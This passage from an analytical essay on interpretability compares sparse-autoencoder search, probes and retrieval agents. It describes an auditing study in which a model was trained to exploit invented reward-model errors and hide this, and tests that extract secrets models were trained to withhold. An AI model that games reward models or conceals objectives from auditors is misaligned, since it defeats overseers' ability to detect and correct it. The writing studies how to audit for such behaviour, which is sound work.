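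The same trial shows how much a name can matter. One latent had two names, "disputes or issues related to billing or refunds" and a vaguer one about the restaurant's attempts to respond to a problem. The first accounted for 10 per cent of the variation in star ratings on new reviews and the second for 0.3 per cent. A researcher with only the vaguer name would have concluded that the latent was useless.

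A latent does not always have one correct name. On a set of Wikipedia articles, the texts that activated one latent most strongly led to the name "articles about Napoleon", although the latent also responded to articles about other European leaders. Movva and colleagues therefore showed the language model examples from a wider range of activity. They chose the range so that the names would be about as specific as the topics Wikipedia's editors use, and they describe this choice as a judgment call that depends on what the researcher needs. The choice brings in background theory after the search has finished. The language model brings in more, because it learned its vocabulary from human writing.

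Nobody has established how often automatic names fail, and Peng and colleagues note that there is no consensus even on how to produce or score them. Of Movva and colleagues' 60 names, 15 failed on new text, but this is not an error rate for naming, since some may have failed because their effects were small or because another name on the list covered the same thing. On the congressional speeches, Movva and colleagues had 14 successes when they used one unchecked name per latent and 15 when they chose the best of three. Jiang and colleagues had descriptions for more than 61,000 latents but wrote new ones for the 200 that mattered most to each comparison, to guard against bad labels.

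Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a language model improved on its own first attempt for most latents. Their program writes a name, tests it on new sentences that should or should not activate the latent, and revises it up to four times. By their seven measures, a revised name ranked first for 64 to 83 per cent of latents, depending on the language model. These percentages do not establish that most first names are poor, because each first name was compared with as many as four revisions. If five names were equally good and ranked at random, a revised one would come first 80 per cent of the time.

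The individual cases are more persuasive. One latent was automatically named "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting", but the tests showed that it responded mainly to informal French. A researcher studying how the network handles French would have passed over it. For another latent, several quite different names did about equally well, and the program reported that no single name fit.

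### Whether the result can be a surprise

Open searches sometimes find things that hardly anyone would have thought to test. Jiang and colleagues searched the training data of Tulu 3, an openly documented language model, for properties that unexpectedly occur together. They found that maths questions in a particular format went with the phrase "I hope it is correct", and that the model had learned to use the phrase in response to that format. Any surprise depends on an expectation, as Popper said, but it is hard to imagine anyone formulating an expectation about this format and this phrase and designing a study to test it.

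The results for headlines are less surprising, since earlier studies had already found that negative words attract clicks. Movva and colleagues' list is more specific, and includes embarrassment and offensive behaviour among the topics that attract clicks. To check that they had added something, they ran a regression that included both their own 15 properties and five hypotheses that another team had derived from the same archive with a language model. All 15 properties remained significant.

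Naming a result limits how surprising it can be. A language model asked to describe in a phrase what ten texts share will normally choose an existing concept. It could have recognized that the objects repelling Dufay's gold leaf were all made of glass, but it would have been much less likely to propose two kinds of electricity. A new concept still depends on a person (or a more capable program) noticing that the available names do not fit.

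### Searches with a known answer

Researchers can find out how much a search misses by planting known patterns in the data. Jiang and colleagues mixed ten artificial texts into 990 ordinary ones. Some of the ten were in Croatian and full of emojis, and others discussed baseball rules in slang. The researchers then searched for pairs of latents that are active together but have names with little in common, and this search recovered the planted combinations. A language model that read the same texts found the combinations when the texts were in some orders and missed them in others. However, the researchers knew what they had planted, and a person still has to pick the interesting pairs from a long list.

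In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues removed that advantage by not telling the searchers what the model had been trained to do. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a program that imitates human judgments to score the chatbot's replies. Marks and colleagues invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on fictional documents about these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and to conceal this. The model also began to exploit the remaining five, so it had apparently learned the general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly.

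Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three of them received its weights and its training data, in which one document in 10,000 was about the invented errors. The important discovery was that the model had learned about these errors, since the full list was easy to obtain afterwards.

| Team | What it could use | Hours until the discovery | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
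| 1 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no autoencoders | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Messages to the model only | Not made | More than 70 |

The first row exaggerates the success of autoencoders. The organisers had planned only one team with autoencoders, and they split it after one member solved the problem in 90 minutes, before most of the others were awake. Team 1 is that one member, so its time is the best result from a larger group. Team 2, the rest of that group, took longer than the team without autoencoders.

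The winning auditor had typed "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and read through almost 200 of the most active latents before finding one about errors in reward models. Marks and colleagues later tried the same sentence in a plain semantic search, which uses a small, separate model to turn each training document into an embedding and ranks the documents by how close they are to the query. One of the planted documents came twentieth. The semantic search did not use the model under investigation, so its success undermines the idea that the latent had revealed hidden knowledge. The latent might have been active on any text about the behaviour of AI.

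Autoencoders did better when the query was an example of the behaviour, such as a conversation in which the chatbot adds chocolate to an unsuitable recipe. Such examples activated the relevant latents, and reading the training texts that activated the same latents led to the planted documents. Semantic search usually failed on these queries, because a recipe does not resemble an article about reward models. This result is the best evidence in the study that the latents reflected something the model had learned. But Marks and colleagues ran these comparisons after the game, when they already knew what a successful latent looked like.

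Marks and colleagues found that 83 latents were active on more than 90 per cent of the markers that open the chatbot's turn in a conversation, and that two of the 83 concerned errors in reward models. An auditor could read all 83 in a day. However, the researchers acknowledge that they thought of looking at the markers only after noticing one of these latents there. That the method works on other models is therefore a hypothesis drawn from this model, and it has to be tested on others.

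The game also did not measure false alarms. Two teams spent time on the model's assumption that the year was 2025, which came from the dates in the fictional documents, and some auditors looked for coded messages in its habit of adding atomic numbers to its answers. Each team had only one model and knew that it probably had something wrong with it, whereas an auditor in ordinary work would have to consider that there might be nothing to find. Marks and colleagues say that four teams of different sizes and backgrounds cannot show which technique is best.

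Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025) have since released a public copy of such a model so that others can compare techniques on it. The copy is useful for developing techniques, but anyone who has read about it knows its secret, so a blind test needs a model with a different one.

### Agents that search without training

Semantic search did well partly because the training documents stated the secret in plain words. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, examined more generally whether autoencoders reveal anything that a search through stored examples would not. They recorded 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, together with the surrounding text, and gave a language model tools to search them. Given an unknown activation, this agent retrieves the most similar ones, reads their texts and guesses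 a concept. It then averages some of the retrieved activations to get a direction for the concept, subtracts that direction from the unknown activation and searches again with what is left.

The procedure needs no training, whereas the autoencoder it was compared with was trained on about a billion activations. The comparison also included an activation oracle, one of the newer tools that answer questions about activations in words. The tasks were to list the main concepts in a passage, detect a given concept, steer a model's output, and recover information that a model had been trained not to reveal.

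The agent outperformed the autoencoder on all of them. In the test that comes closest to an audit, 20 models had each learned a secret word that they hinted at but would not state. The oracle found the word, or one closely related to it, 80 per cent of the time, the agent 73 per cent and the autoencoder 51 per cent. The abstract's claim that the agent beats the other two methods at extracting secrets is too strong. The agent did come first in another test, where the secret was the user's supposed gender, with 94 per cent against 91 for the oracle and 72 for the autoencoder.

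The comparison was less even on the task that matters most for open search, listing the concepts in an activation averaged over a passage. The agent did badly at first on summaries of bills in Congress because its store held few legal documents. Balasubramanian and Feizi added some, none of them from the test set, and its results recovered. They rightly count the ability to add documents as an advantage, but they did so after seeing where the agent failed, and they gave the autoencoder no similar help. Movva and colleagues, by contrast, trained an autoencoder on each collection of texts they studied. Poor results on bills from a general-purpose autoencoder do not show that one trained on bills would also do poorly.

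Still, the results shift the burden of proof to defenders of autoencoders. They can no longer just present an interesting latent. They have to compare the autoencoder with a search through the same texts, which might have found the idea more easily.

### A test that could decide

No experiment has yet compared open and targeted search on problems that neither side had chosen. Probes do well when the examiner picks the concept, and in Marks and colleagues' game the instructions mentioned concerning behaviours. A fairer test would need independent people to plant the problems. Before it began, the targeted team would give the organisers a list of the concepts it had probes for or planned to build probes for, and the open team would give them the names of its latents. The organisers would then use only problems that appeared on neither list, or report those problems separately from the rest.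 Otherwise one team might succeed because somebody had already thought of the answer.

Both teams would need the same budget of researcher time and computing. It should cover training the autoencoder (or a share of that training, if the open team could use the autoencoder for many audits), writing labelled examples for the probes, reading latents, and following false leads. A third team with only semantic search, or an agent like Balasubramanian and Feizi's, would show whether either of the other approaches is worth the time and computing it takes.

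Some of the models should have no planted problem, and the teams should not know how many. A team that flags every model will never miss a problem, so the organisers have to count false alarms as well as misses. Beauchemin and Staley found physicists weighing these two kinds of error against each other. False alarms matter more when real problems are rare. Suppose that one model in 50 has a hidden objective, and that a method flags 80 per cent of those models but also 10 per cent of sound ones. Among 1,000 models, it would flag 16 of the 20 bad ones and 98 of the 980 sound ones, so only one alarm in seven would be right. Each alarm should therefore come with a prediction about how the model will behave on untried prompts, which the organisers can check.

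The number of models matters too. Suppose both teams examine 20 faulty models, and on ten of them one team succeeds and the other fails. If the methods were equally good, one team or the other would win at least eight of those ten about 11 per cent of the time, and at least nine about 2 per cent of the time. Marks and colleagues had only one faulty model, and even with 20, only a lopsided result would be strong evidence that one method was better.

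A test built from planted problems cannot include one that nobody has imagined, however large its budget, because whoever plants a problem has already thought of it. The organisers could partly get round this by including models with accidental faults from ordinary training that people discovered only later, such as Tulu 3's hopeful phrase. Misses would then be harder to count, because nobody knows how many other faults such a model has.
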